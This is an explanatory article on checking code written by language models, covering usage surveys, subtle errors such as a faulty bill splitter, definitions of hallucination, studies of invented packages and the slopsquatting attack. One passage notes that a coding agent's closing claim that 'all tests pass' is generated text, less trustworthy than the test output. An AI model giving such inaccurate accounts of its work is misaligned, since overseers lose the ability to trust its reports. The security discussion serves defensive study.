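# Checking code written by language models: invented functions, inconsistent answers and the programmer's own understanding

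## What does it mean to check code that a language model wrote?

Checking code means finding out whether a program does what people need before they depend on it. Programmers have always had to check their own code and each other's, and now they also have to check code written by language models. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text and code, and they write by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Their code usually looks competent, with sensible names, a tidy layout and comments that explain what each part is for. But some of it is wrong, and the person who asked for it may never have read it closely. It can therefore be unclear whether the code is right and whether the people responsible for it still know how it works.

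### How a language model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols such as a bracket. It calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, based on the request, any project files provided and the text it has written so far. The software around the model picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A twenty-line function takes a couple of hundred such steps.

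If the tokens of a finished program are x₁ to xₙ, the probability that the model gives to the whole program is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(program | request) = P(x₁ | request) × P(x₂ | request, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | request, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in that product represents whether the program runs or does what the request asked. Suppose an online shop wants free shipping on orders over $50, and the model has written `if order_total >`. The next token is very probably `50`, since the request contains that number and a great deal of existing code has this shape. `50` would have been just as probable if the model had written `>=` (greater than or equal to) instead. The two versions look equally good, but only the one with `>=` gives free shipping on an order of exactly $50.

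Most published code more or less works, so models trained to imitate it tend to write working code too. AI companies also train their models by running the output against tests and rewarding the versions that pass. This training makes correct code likely, often very likely, but not certain, because the model chooses each token without running the program.

Programmers usually rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for jobs such as reading a spreadsheet or taking a card payment. The functions and parameters that a library offers to other programs are its API. Programmers download libraries by name from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for the language Python or npm for JavaScript. A model working from its training alone does not look names up in the registry or the library's manual. It generates the name of a package or function the way it generates any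 other text, so a name can follow the usual pattern even if no such package or function exists.

### Completion, chat and agents

How much a person has to check, and when, depends on how they use the model. With completion, the model proposes the next few lines as the programmer types in an editor, and the programmer accepts or rejects each proposal. They still decide what goes into the program and see every line as it arrives. With chat, the person describes a task in ordinary language and gets back a function or a whole file, which they then have to put in the right place and run.

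A coding agent takes over those steps as well. It is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. In *Repository and Issue Characteristics of Early GenAI Adopters on GitHub* (2026), the main distinction is that users of assistants such as GitHub Copilot (in its original form) and ChatGPT still write and review code themselves, while agents such as Claude Code aim to carry out a task from start to finish with little human involvement. The person is left to make the request and judge the result.

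Unlike a model that only generates text, an agent can run code and respond to the result. The model writes a command, such as one to run the project's tests, and ordinary software executes it and adds the output to the text that the model continues from. If the program crashes, that text includes the error message, and the agent can attempt a repair. Agents can thus fix many mistakes that a chat user would once have found by hand, before anyone sees them. But running commands only exposes the mistakes that those commands trigger. The agent's closing summary ("all tests pass") is also generated text, so the test output itself is better evidence.

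### How many developers use these tools, and for how much code

Most professional developers now use agents, though estimates of how many vary widely between surveys. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in May–July 2026, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found much lower daily use of AI agents at work, at 37% of respondents in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Part of the gap arises because Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also counted executives, students and academic researchers, but even among its developers the figure was only 40%.

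Neither survey is ideal. JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers, but it sells programming tools, including agents. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so its respondents are not a random sample. Even so, the use of AI tools has clearly grown. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools of any kind rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Stack Overflow reworded the question in 2026, so that year's figure is hard to compare with earlier ones.

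Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots. These users mostly have AI generate code in areas they already know (67%) and look for bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. But AI-written code still reaches live systems. In a survey of more than 1,100 professional developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 58% used AI on business-critical or mission-critical services.

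The share of code that AI writes is harder to pin down. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that, on average, about 47% of the code they had produced for work in the previous month came entirely from agents, 38% from themselves with some AI help, and 27% from themselves alone. (The shares add up to more than 100% because developers chose from ranges such as 21–40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Around 22% of developers had agents write more than four fifths of their code, and seniors were more likely to do so than juniors. Sonar's respondents estimated that 42% of the code they committed in 2025 was AI-generated or AI-assisted.

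*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* reports that, by Google's account, AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024, with engineers reviewing and accepting the result. Google's figure rose to 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which also notes that no one has measured the share across the whole industry.

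The most recent figure comes from a count rather than a survey. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, found that agents had drafted more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) opened there in September 2026, about 110 million of them, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which reported the count, notes that it does not assess the quality or usefulness of the software. The figure is also a share of proposed changes, which vary greatly in size, so it is not the share of code that agents wrote.

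### From request to use

Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes the software development life cycle as the path from planning through coding, testing and release. The shop's free-shipping rule can go through all of these stages in an afternoon.

A shop's manager writes one line in a task list: "Orders over $50 ship free." Before any code exists, someone could catch an error by asking whether an order of exactly $50 counts and whether the $50 is before or after discounts.

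A developer gives the line to a coding agent. The agent searches the project for the file that calculates shipping, edits it, and perhaps adds a package to do part of the job. The editor may flag a function that does not exist. The developer can also read the edits as they appear, but that is hard when the agent changes a dozen files in a few minutes.

The next check is the test suite, a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test places a $60 order and checks that the shipping fee is zero. Another places a $40 order and checks that the fee is the usual $6. If the code returns anything else, the test fails and the agent or the developer looks for the cause. The suite won't catch a mistake at exactly $50 unless somebody has written a test for that amount.

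The developer then opens a pull request, so that others can inspect the change before it takes effect. A server typically runs the tests again, often along with static analysis tools, which examine code for faults without running it. A colleague reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for revisions. The reviewer may notice things that no test covers, for instance that the new code uses the order total before subtracting the customer's voucher.

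Merging adds the change to the main codebase, where other developers start to build on it and errors become harder to remove. After release, customers use the code, and any remaining error turns up as a complaint, a crash report or an odd figure in the accounts, or goes unnoticed.

Coding agents speed up the writing of code, but much of the extra work then falls on reviewers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects from 300 million work events. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but with agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Weaker code could explain this pattern, as could bigger changes or changes that reviewers find harder to follow. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose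 changes to, face the same pressure. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes contributions written partly or wholly by AI outpacing what many projects' maintainers can handle. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes thorough human review of all AI-generated code as unlikely at the present volume and speed.

### Three questions for a checker

The most basic check is whether the code runs, and much of this check can be automated. In some programming languages, the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the computer, rejects a call to a missing function before the program starts. Python and JavaScript usually report such a mistake only when the faulty line runs, so a mistake in a line that handles a rare case can go unnoticed for months. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* gives an example from librealsense, a widely used open-source library for depth cameras,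 in which GitHub Copilot introduced undefined variables that caused an error when the program ran.

Code that runs can still do the wrong thing, so a checker also asks whether it meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do. One specification might be "Orders over $50 ship free." Code that tests whether the total is `> 50` meets it, but code that tests for `>= 50` wrongly gives free shipping to an order of exactly $50. Tests compare the program with the specification on the inputs that someone chose. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, can cover every input, but someone must first write the specification in mathematical form.

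Code can match its specification and still not do what the user wanted. Suppose the shop's advertisement promises free shipping "from $50", but the manager wrote "over" in the specification without thinking about it. The `>` version runs, passes its tests and matches the specification, but it charges for shipping on an order of exactly $50, which the advertisement said would be free. Tests and proofs compare code with a specification, so they cannot detect that the specification differs from what the manager meant if nobody has written that down. A model can help by listing the doubtful cases, but the manager has to settle them. Engineers often call the comparison with the specification "verification" and the comparison with the user's actual need "validation".

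The distinction between specification and code is less clear when a language model writes the program, because the request is usually much shorter than the code. The manager's one-line request doesn't mention overseas orders, gift cards or refunds that bring an order back under $50, but the code has to handle each of them somehow. The generated program therefore contains decisions that no person made, and a reviewer who only compares the code with the request has nothing to check those decisions against.

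Four different things can go wrong with the shop's shipping rule, and each can happen without the others. Charging for shipping on a $50 order when the shop promised not to is an error in the code. Approving the pull request without looking at it is a failure to check, even if the code is correct. A developer who can't explain how the shop now calculates its shipping fee doesn't understand that program well, though it may run fine until somebody needs to change it. And a developer who could once have written the rule unaided but no longer can has lost a skill, which will matter on other programs too.

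## How does AI-written code go wrong while looking right?

The most harmful errors tend to be in code that runs and reads well but does something slightly different from what people need. These errors are harder to notice than a crash on the first line.

### The kinds of error

A model may use a name that does not exist. For the shop's shipping rule, it might write `order.total_after_discounts()` when orders have no such method. Python stops with an error there, but JavaScript can let a similar mistake pass. If the code reads `order.discountedTotal` and the order has no such property, the value is `undefined`, and the comparison `undefined > 50` is false. The shop then charges everyone for shipping, and no error message appears.

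A model that misreads a request can write working code that does the wrong job. Suppose the manager writes, "Remove customers who haven't ordered in two years from the newsletter," and the model writes code that deletes those customers' accounts. Every function the code calls exists, the code finds the right customers, and a test that checks that they no longer get the newsletter will pass.

Other code works for ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones. Confusing `>` with `>=` at a $50 threshold affects only orders of exactly $50. Empty lists, names with apostrophes, February 29 and two customers buying the last item at the same moment can cause similar errors.

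New code can also conflict with the rest of the project. Many online shops store prices as whole cents to avoid rounding errors. If a shop does this and wants to offer free shipping on orders over $50, the check `if order_total > 50` will give it to any order over 50 cents. The same line would be correct in a project that stores prices in dollars, so a reviewer who sees only the changed lines can't tell that it is wrong.

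Finally, code can do everything the request asked and still be insecure. Say the shop shows a customer's order at a web address that ends in the order number. The page works when customers open their own orders. But if the code never checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, anyone can read strangers' names and addresses by changing the number.

### A bill that does not add up

Suppose someone asks for a function that splits a bill, in cents, evenly among a group of people. A model might write this in Python:

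```python
def split(total, n):
    """Split a bill of total cents evenly among n people."""
    return [round(total / n)] * n
```

The names are clear, the comment matches the request, and `round` is a real function. A test with 100 cents and 4 people gives 25 cents each, which adds up to 100. But with 3 people, each share is 33.33 cents, which rounds to 33, so the group pays only 99. If 3 people split 200 cents, each share is 66.67 cents, which rounds to 67, and the group pays 201.

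The size of the error depends on the remainder. Write the total as

total = q × n + r, where 0 ≤ r < n

so that q is the number of whole cents everyone can pay and r is what is left over. If r is less than half of n, the function rounds down and loses r cents. If r is more than half of n, it rounds up and collects n − r cents too many. (At exactly half, Python rounds to the nearest even number, so a 5-cent bill for two people loses a cent and a 7-cent bill gains one.) The shares add up only when r is zero.

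For three people, that means two out of every three totals are wrong. The failing inputs are common, but people who make up examples prefer round numbers that divide evenly.

A correct version divides the bill equally in whole cents, then adds one cent to some people's shares until the leftover cents are covered, so three people pay 34, 33 and 33 cents of a 100-cent bill. Someone still has to decide who pays the extra cent, because the request did not specify it. The request also left out the requirement that the shares add up to the bill, because people who split bills take that for granted.

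### Which of these errors are hallucinations?

Researchers often call errors like these "hallucinations", but they disagree about how much the word covers. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, use it narrowly. They start from a textbook definition, a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world, and for code they take those facts to be existing libraries, APIs and any context the user provided. A missing package, function or parameter therefore counts, as does misuse of a data type that a library defines. A syntax error does not, because they regard it as equivalent to a grammatical mistake. They also describe hallucinated code as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. That description fits `order.total_after_discounts()` but not the bill splitter, which uses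 only things that exist.

Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), uses "hallucination" much more widely, to cover code that is invalid or fails to run and code that runs but does not meet its functional requirements. Under this definition, a program with a missing bracket is a hallucination, and so is the bill splitter if the shares have to add up. Tian and colleagues (2025) also include plausible code that cannot run or does not meet its requirements, a definition that Miranda-Pena and colleagues contrast with their own.

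Another approach sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) describes three classes, taken from earlier work by Liu and colleagues. "Intent conflicting" code departs from what the user asked for, "context deviation" code doesn't match the surrounding code or the model's own earlier output, and "knowledge conflicting" code violates facts or programming conventions. Invented packages belong in the last class.

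Applied to the kinds of error above, the definitions give different answers:

| Error | A hallucination for Miranda-Pena and colleagues? | A hallucination for Klassert? | Class in the scheme that Zheng and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Knowledge conflicting |
| Misread request | Only if it contradicts context from the user | Yes | Intent conflicting |
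| Wrong at the edges | No | Yes, if the requirements cover those inputs | No obvious class |
| Conflict with the project | Yes, if the user provided the relevant files | Yes, if the code fails or breaks a requirement | Context deviation |
| Works but is insecure | No | Only if security is among the requirements | Knowledge conflicting, if it breaks a convention |

A reported hallucination rate can depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. According to Miranda-Pena and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled data types and structures incorrectly 10% of the time, but that its code conflicted with outside knowledge, such as which modules exist, in only 0.6% of cases. Quoting the 10% figure as the rate at which GPT-4 invents things would greatly overstate that rate.

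Even with a narrow definition, invented features are hard to count exactly. Miranda-Pena and colleagues count four types of Python error as signs of an invented feature, including the "type error". But Python also raises a type error when a program adds a number to a piece of text, which is an ordinary mistake, not an invented feature.

It makes sense to keep "code hallucination" for code that relies on something that does not exist. There is a fair case for a wider definition that includes wrong calculations, since a model produces them by the same process as invented functions and the user suffers from both. But programmers were writing code that missed its requirements long before language models existed, and "bug" already covers it. The narrow definition is also more useful for checking code, because a tool can look up whether a function exists without knowing what the user wanted, whereas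 it could not look up that the shares of a bill must add up.

### Why tidy code is hard to doubt

When people write code carelessly, it often shows. Variable names change halfway through a file, old lines are left commented out, and comments describe an earlier version of the function. A reviewer who notices this slows down and reads the logic more carefully. This works reasonably well because a programmer who rushed the names often rushed the logic too.

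A language model doesn't need extra time or care to write good names and comments. They are the likely next tokens whether or not the calculation is right. How much a reviewer can learn from tidiness depends on how much more often correct code looks tidy than faulty code does:

odds(correct | tidy) = odds(correct) × P(tidy | correct) / P(tidy | faulty)

Suppose that 80% of a colleague's correct changes look tidy, but only 40% of the faulty ones do. Seeing that a change is tidy then doubles the odds that it is correct, for example from 4:1 to 8:1. If 98% of a model's correct changes look tidy and so do 96% of its faulty ones, the odds rise by only about 2%. These percentages are made up, but they show how a reviewer's habit of judging code by its tidiness can stop working without the reviewer noticing.

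Comments can make this worse. The model could easily have written "The shares always add up to the total" above the faulty bill splitter. A reader who sees that comment first may assume it is true when reading the code. When a person writes such a comment, it is at least some evidence that they thought about the total.

Klassert writes that models can produce "fluent, convincing, and still incorrect code", and Zheng and colleagues say that hallucinated code is difficult to detect through manual inspection alone. Both claims are background to experiments on models, not measurements of what reviewers miss.

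A model's internal calculations may contain signs of errors that don't show in its text. Klassert trained small classifiers on the hidden states of four open-weight models (the numbers a model computes before choosing each token). In the best setting, a set of algorithmic puzzles, a classifier scored a correct program higher than an incorrect one about 90% of the time (an AUROC of 0.90). Finding the faulty line was much harder unless the program was already known to be wrong. In that case, the faulty line was among the classifier's three top-ranked lines 81% of the time in the best setting. The classifiers often did worse on kinds of task they had not been trained on. Someone using a commercial model through a chat window or an agent normally sees only the text, not the hidden states.

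Many developers recognize the problem. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked which frustrations respondents had met when using AI tools. Of the 31,476 who answered, 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% chose "Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming". People sometimes swap the two percentages, as does Stack Overflow's own blog post about the results, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

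The 66% is the share of people who had run into the problem, so it does not show how often AI-written code is almost right. The figure also predates the wide use of agents, which will have removed some of these errors.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of those asked about trust in AI output chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", the most common answer. The company contrasts the 87% who expressed some level of trust with 31% a year earlier. At least part of the rise probably comes from the wording, because in 2025 people rated their trust in the accuracy of AI output, while the new question offered conditional answers such as trusting it for low-risk tasks only.

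### Code that works but is insecure

Ordinary tests reveal little about security because they mostly try what honest users do. A test of the shop's order page logs in as a customer, opens that customer's order and checks that the right items appear. The code fails only when an attacker tries other people's order numbers and is shown their orders.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026) scores function and security separately. It contains 150 scenarios, each involving a security vulnerability and set at three levels that differ in how much code the agent has to write, for a total of 450 tasks in seven programming languages. One test suite checks whether the agent's code works and another checks whether it is secure. The researchers validated both suites on vulnerable and repaired versions of the code.

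The six frontier models tested wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them passed both the functional and the security tests in only 25.1%. At least 65% of each model's working solutions therefore failed the security tests. The best model was also inconsistent, passing both sets of tests at all three levels in only 12% of scenarios.

Every scenario in the benchmark is built around a possible vulnerability, whereas much everyday code, such as a function that sorts a list of colors, gives an attacker little to exploit. The figures therefore describe code in which a security mistake is possible, and they do not mean that two thirds of all working AI-written code is insecure.

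An earlier benchmark, *BaxBench* (2025), found a smaller gap. It had models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, and then attacked the code. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced correct code 62% of the time, and the researchers could exploit about half of the correct programs that each model wrote. Models have since become much better at writing code that works. But the two benchmarks use different tasks and attacks, so their results can't show whether security has improved or declined.

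Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models tested over four years, with no improvement in that time. The best of the 11 models added in 2026, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode sells code-security tools, so it benefits from such findings. Its pass rate also covers only security. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out that a program that does nothing avoids every weakness, so a security score is hard to interpret without a score for function.

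The number of weaknesses a study finds depends heavily on how it looks for them. Some benchmarks match code against known insecure patterns, while others run it and attack it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites an earlier study of code from GitHub Copilot in which the pattern-matching tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people who read the same code found it in 73.84%. A low count from a pattern-matching tool may therefore mean only that the tool missed most of the problems.

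Published rates of vulnerable code vary widely. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites one study that used formal verification on 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62.07% of them vulnerable. In another study it cites, GPT-4 generated 2,500 websites in PHP, and at least 11.16% of them had a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. The studies looked at different languages and kinds of program, and an attacker can't necessarily exploit every flaw that formal verification finds.

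The existing project also affects how secure the new code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) had agents add code to C and C++ projects with either secure or insecure existing code. Every agent produced secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure. Agents generally benefit from following a project's conventions, as with the shop's prices in cents, but here doing so may have led them to copy the project's mistakes.

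For these tasks, a solution counted as secure if the project could be built and a prepared attack no longer worked, whether or not the new code did what it was supposed to do. A separate experiment with standalone backends required solutions to pass tests of both function and security. In that experiment, a general instruction to follow security best practices, without naming a particular vulnerability, substantially improved the results of all three agents tested.

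## How often do models invent packages and functions, and what harm follows?

In the largest recent test, models invented about 4% to 5% of the packages they named. Most of these invented names only lead to an error message. But anyone can register a package under an invented name, and the same code then installs whatever that person uploaded.

### Why invented names look real

Package names tend to follow patterns. A Python package for an online service often takes the service's name and adds `py`, `api` or `client`. Suppose the shop wants to print labels for a small parcel carrier. The model's training data contains plenty of code for the big carriers and hardly any for this one, so the model is most likely to write a name that fits the usual pattern. The real package may have a slightly different name, or there may be no package at all. Function names follow patterns too. If a library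 has `read_csv` and `read_json`, a model may well write `read_yaml`, whether or not the library has it.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, compared 76,489 invented Python package names with real ones. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real name and almost half differed by six or more, so most were not simple misspellings. About 9% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Less than 0.2% were the names of packages that PyPI had since deleted, though the researchers had expected there to be many of these.

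Unlucky random choices don't explain most inventions either. Models invented far more packages when randomness was very high. But the rate also rose slightly when the researchers restricted models to the more probable tokens, so an invented name can evidently be the most likely continuation.

Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues examined closely could tell real packages from invented ones in their own output more than 75% of the time when asked about each name separately. So the models often had the information needed to avoid an invented name but did not use it while writing code. The researchers leave the causes as an open question.

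### The 2024 baseline

The same study is usually cited on package hallucinations, which are references in generated code to packages that don't exist in any registry. The researchers gave 16 models coding questions in Python and JavaScript, half taken from Stack Overflow and half written by a model from the descriptions of popular packages. They collected 576,000 code samples and compared the package names with lists from PyPI and npm.

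On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. In total, the models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names.

The commercial figure comes from only three models, all from OpenAI's GPT series. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers got most of the package names by asking each model which packages its code or the original task required. A programmer whose code fails because a package is missing might well ask the same question, but the answer can include packages that the code never uses.

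To find out whether models repeat their inventions, the researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the model repeated the invented name all ten times, and in 39% it never did. Repeated names are more dangerous because an attacker can predict that other users will see them too. Different models mostly invented different names, though, and 81% of the names were each produced by only one model.

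### The same questions in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The November 2026 version of the paper replaces all the figures in the three earlier versions, some of which were wrong. For this version, Churilov looked up every doubtful name in the live registries, using two methods and two rounds of checks, and counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it.

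The paper reports two rates:

mention-level rate = invented package mentions / all package mentions

generation-level rate = answers with at least one invented package / all answers

Suppose a model answers 100 requests and names 200 packages, and eight of those packages are invented and appear in five of the answers. Its mention-level rate is 4% (eight of 200 packages) and its generation-level rate is 5% (five of 100 answers). A programmer can use the first rate to judge how far to trust a package name, and the second to estimate how often an answer will contain an invented one.

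Refusals distort the generation-level rate. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. Such an answer can't contain an invented package, but it still counts in the denominator. If r is the share of refusals, then

generation-level rate = (1 − r) × rate among the other answers

A model could therefore bring its rate close to zero by answering almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the requests and has the lowest generation-level rate of the five models but the highest mention-level rate. The last column of this table corrects for refusals by dividing each generation-level rate by 1 − r, where r is the share of requests the model refused.

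| Model | Mention-level rate | Refusals | Generation-level rate | Generation-level rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.27% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.77% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.11% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 1.97% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.51% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

When refusals are excluded, GPT-5.4-mini drops from first place to third. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because the requests a model refuses may be easier or harder than the ones it answers.

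The earlier versions of the paper had also miscounted import names. An `import` line in Python names a module, which can have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, people install the image-processing package `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. If a program searches PyPI for `cv2`, finds nothing and reports an invention, it has flagged correct code. When Churilov fixed this and some smaller errors, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were import names of real packages.

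Other studies can make a similar mistake by counting modules from Python's standard library, which come with the language and need no installation, as invented packages. Djire, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that this mistake raised the average rate of invented packages in their tests from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov checked for this error and found none.

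Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024 and that open models have caught up. The conclusion about open models rests on only one, DeepSeek V3.2, and smaller open models may still do much worse. The comparison with 2024 is also rough, partly because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues avoided import lines and mostly asked the models for package names. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so some may have been in the newer models' training data, which could make the 2026 rates too low.

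Questions written by a model led to invented packages about twice as often as questions from Stack Overflow. All five models invented more packages in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

### Rust

Zheng and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write code in Rust, a language common in operating systems and browsers. They extracted 48,494 references to crates, Rust's packages, and found no match for 22.23% of them in their list of real crates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate (16.18%) and Claude 4 Opus the highest (26.90%). Among the open models, larger versions did no better than smaller ones.

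Models invent fewer than a fifth of the crates they use. About 45% of the unmatched names were parts of Rust's standard library that the code referred to as if they were separate crates. Without these, the rate is roughly 12%. The count may also include extraction errors, since five of the ten most frequent names are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, which could come from a program misreading tab characters.

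The invented names were also closer to real ones than in Python. Excluding the standard-library confusions, 86% were within five characters of an existing crate, and the most common difference was a missing hyphen.

Most of these mistakes stop the program from compiling. Rust downloads a crate only if the project's configuration file lists it, so a wrong reference in the code installs nothing by itself. The danger arises when a programmer or an agent tries to fix the error by adding the missing crate to that file.

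### When the request contains the invented name

Sometimes the false name comes from the user, who may have misremembered it or copied it from another model's answer. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether models notice. They wrote 270 impossible requests, some naming a package or function that does not exist and others asking for something mathematically impossible, such as lossless compression that shrinks every file. Because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on these, they also wrote 91 controls, which are nearly identical requests with the impossible part changed, for instance by replacing the fictional package with a real one.

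The 17 open-weight models made something up in 54% of their answers to the impossible requests. They refused or flagged the problem in 31%, and in the other 15% they gave another sound answer, such as correcting a misspelled name. The best model, MiniMax-M3, made something up 23% of the time, and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, did so 90% of the time. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 controls.

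Larger models were much better at recognizing mathematical and logical impossibilities, with the failure rate falling from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. For packages, functions and features that sound real but do not exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%, and for npm packages and Rust crates the largest models still complied with 85% of the requests. This makes sense because a model can work out from general principles that no method shrinks every file, but it can't tell from a well-formed name whether a package exists.

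The models accepted misspelled versions of real package names 14% of the time, but correctly spelled names of fictional npm packages 94% of the time. Requests that began "For our internal docs" also had a higher failure rate (64%) than those that began "I'm learning" (43%).

These percentages measure how often models go along with a false name they are given, so they are much higher than the rate at which models invent one themselves. The controls are a better guide to ordinary use. The models made something up in about 5% of their control answers. In roughly three quarters of those cases, or about 3% of all control answers, the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist. This includes invented functions as well as packages. MiniMax-M3, for instance, called methods that Java's standard library does not have. Older, smaller models did worst. CodeLlama 7B made something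 up on 16% of the controls, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 4 31B did so on none.

The study has limits. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers, though its judgments matched a human's on 94% of a sample of 138. The researchers did not test closed commercial models. Dasu and colleagues also define hallucination broadly, to include working code with a false claim in its comments. Such code made up 43% of the hallucinations they found.

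### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a malicious package under a name that language models tend to invent. A person who follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's code, which may run as soon as the installation starts. That code may be able to read passwords and source code on a developer's computer or change the program under development. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because PyPI and npm let anyone publish and, according to Churilov, do not review first-time uploads.

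Names that several models invent are especially useful to an attacker, because one malicious package could reach users of all those models. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Just over half differed by one character from the name of a registered package. One likely cause is that different companies train on the same tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by an informal name. Another is that models extend a naming convention too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules whose names look like those of separate packages, although Ember ships them all in one package. Outsiders can't register those names, because npm reserves them for the organization behind Ember.

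People do register invented names, but not often. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, 25 (1.1%) had become real packages about six months later. At least one contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who registered the names to keep attackers away.

Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered afterwards, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, a rate of about 1% in both groups. But the groups were small, and the test would probably have missed any effect unless it raised the registration rate to around 10%.

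The models also suggested the names of at least 23 real packages that had hosted malware and that the registries had since removed. npm now holds 13 of these names itself, so attackers can't reuse them. The other ten were on PyPI, and a model that keeps suggesting them would send users to any new package published there under the same name.

### Is an invented name the least dangerous mistake?

Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that developers worry too much about invented functions and libraries. Anyone who runs the code gets an error straight away and can fix it or paste the error back into the model, and an agent can do this by itself. He writes, "With code you get a powerful form of fact checking for free." In his view, the real risk is code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing, and the only remedy is to try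 it out thoroughly.

This is mostly right for functions, except in lines that rarely run and in languages such as JavaScript, where some missing names cause no error. A wrong calculation like the bill splitter's can go unnoticed for years.

Running the code is a less reliable way to catch invented packages than invented functions, because the package has to be installed first. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and does no harm. If an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code may run before the programmer's own code does. The package might also do what the programmer wanted, and then no error would appear.

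Willison's earlier *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a test showing that people do install invented packages. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept giving a wrong install name for a real tool, so he published a harmless package under that name, which had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer people than that probably followed a model's advice.

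A programmer can also install the wrong package without any attack. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran a small open model on 300 Python requests, about a third of them designed to provoke inventions, and flagged suspicious package names. Of the 179 flags, 90 were for names that already existed on PyPI. Of these, 36 were for `pil`, which comes from the import name of a real image library, Pillow. They describe the existing packages as squats and low-quality lookalikes, but they judged them from details such as the number of maintainers and did not show that any was malicious. Installing a package by its import name can therefore fetch a different package from the one the code needs, and checking that the name exists would not reveal the mistake.

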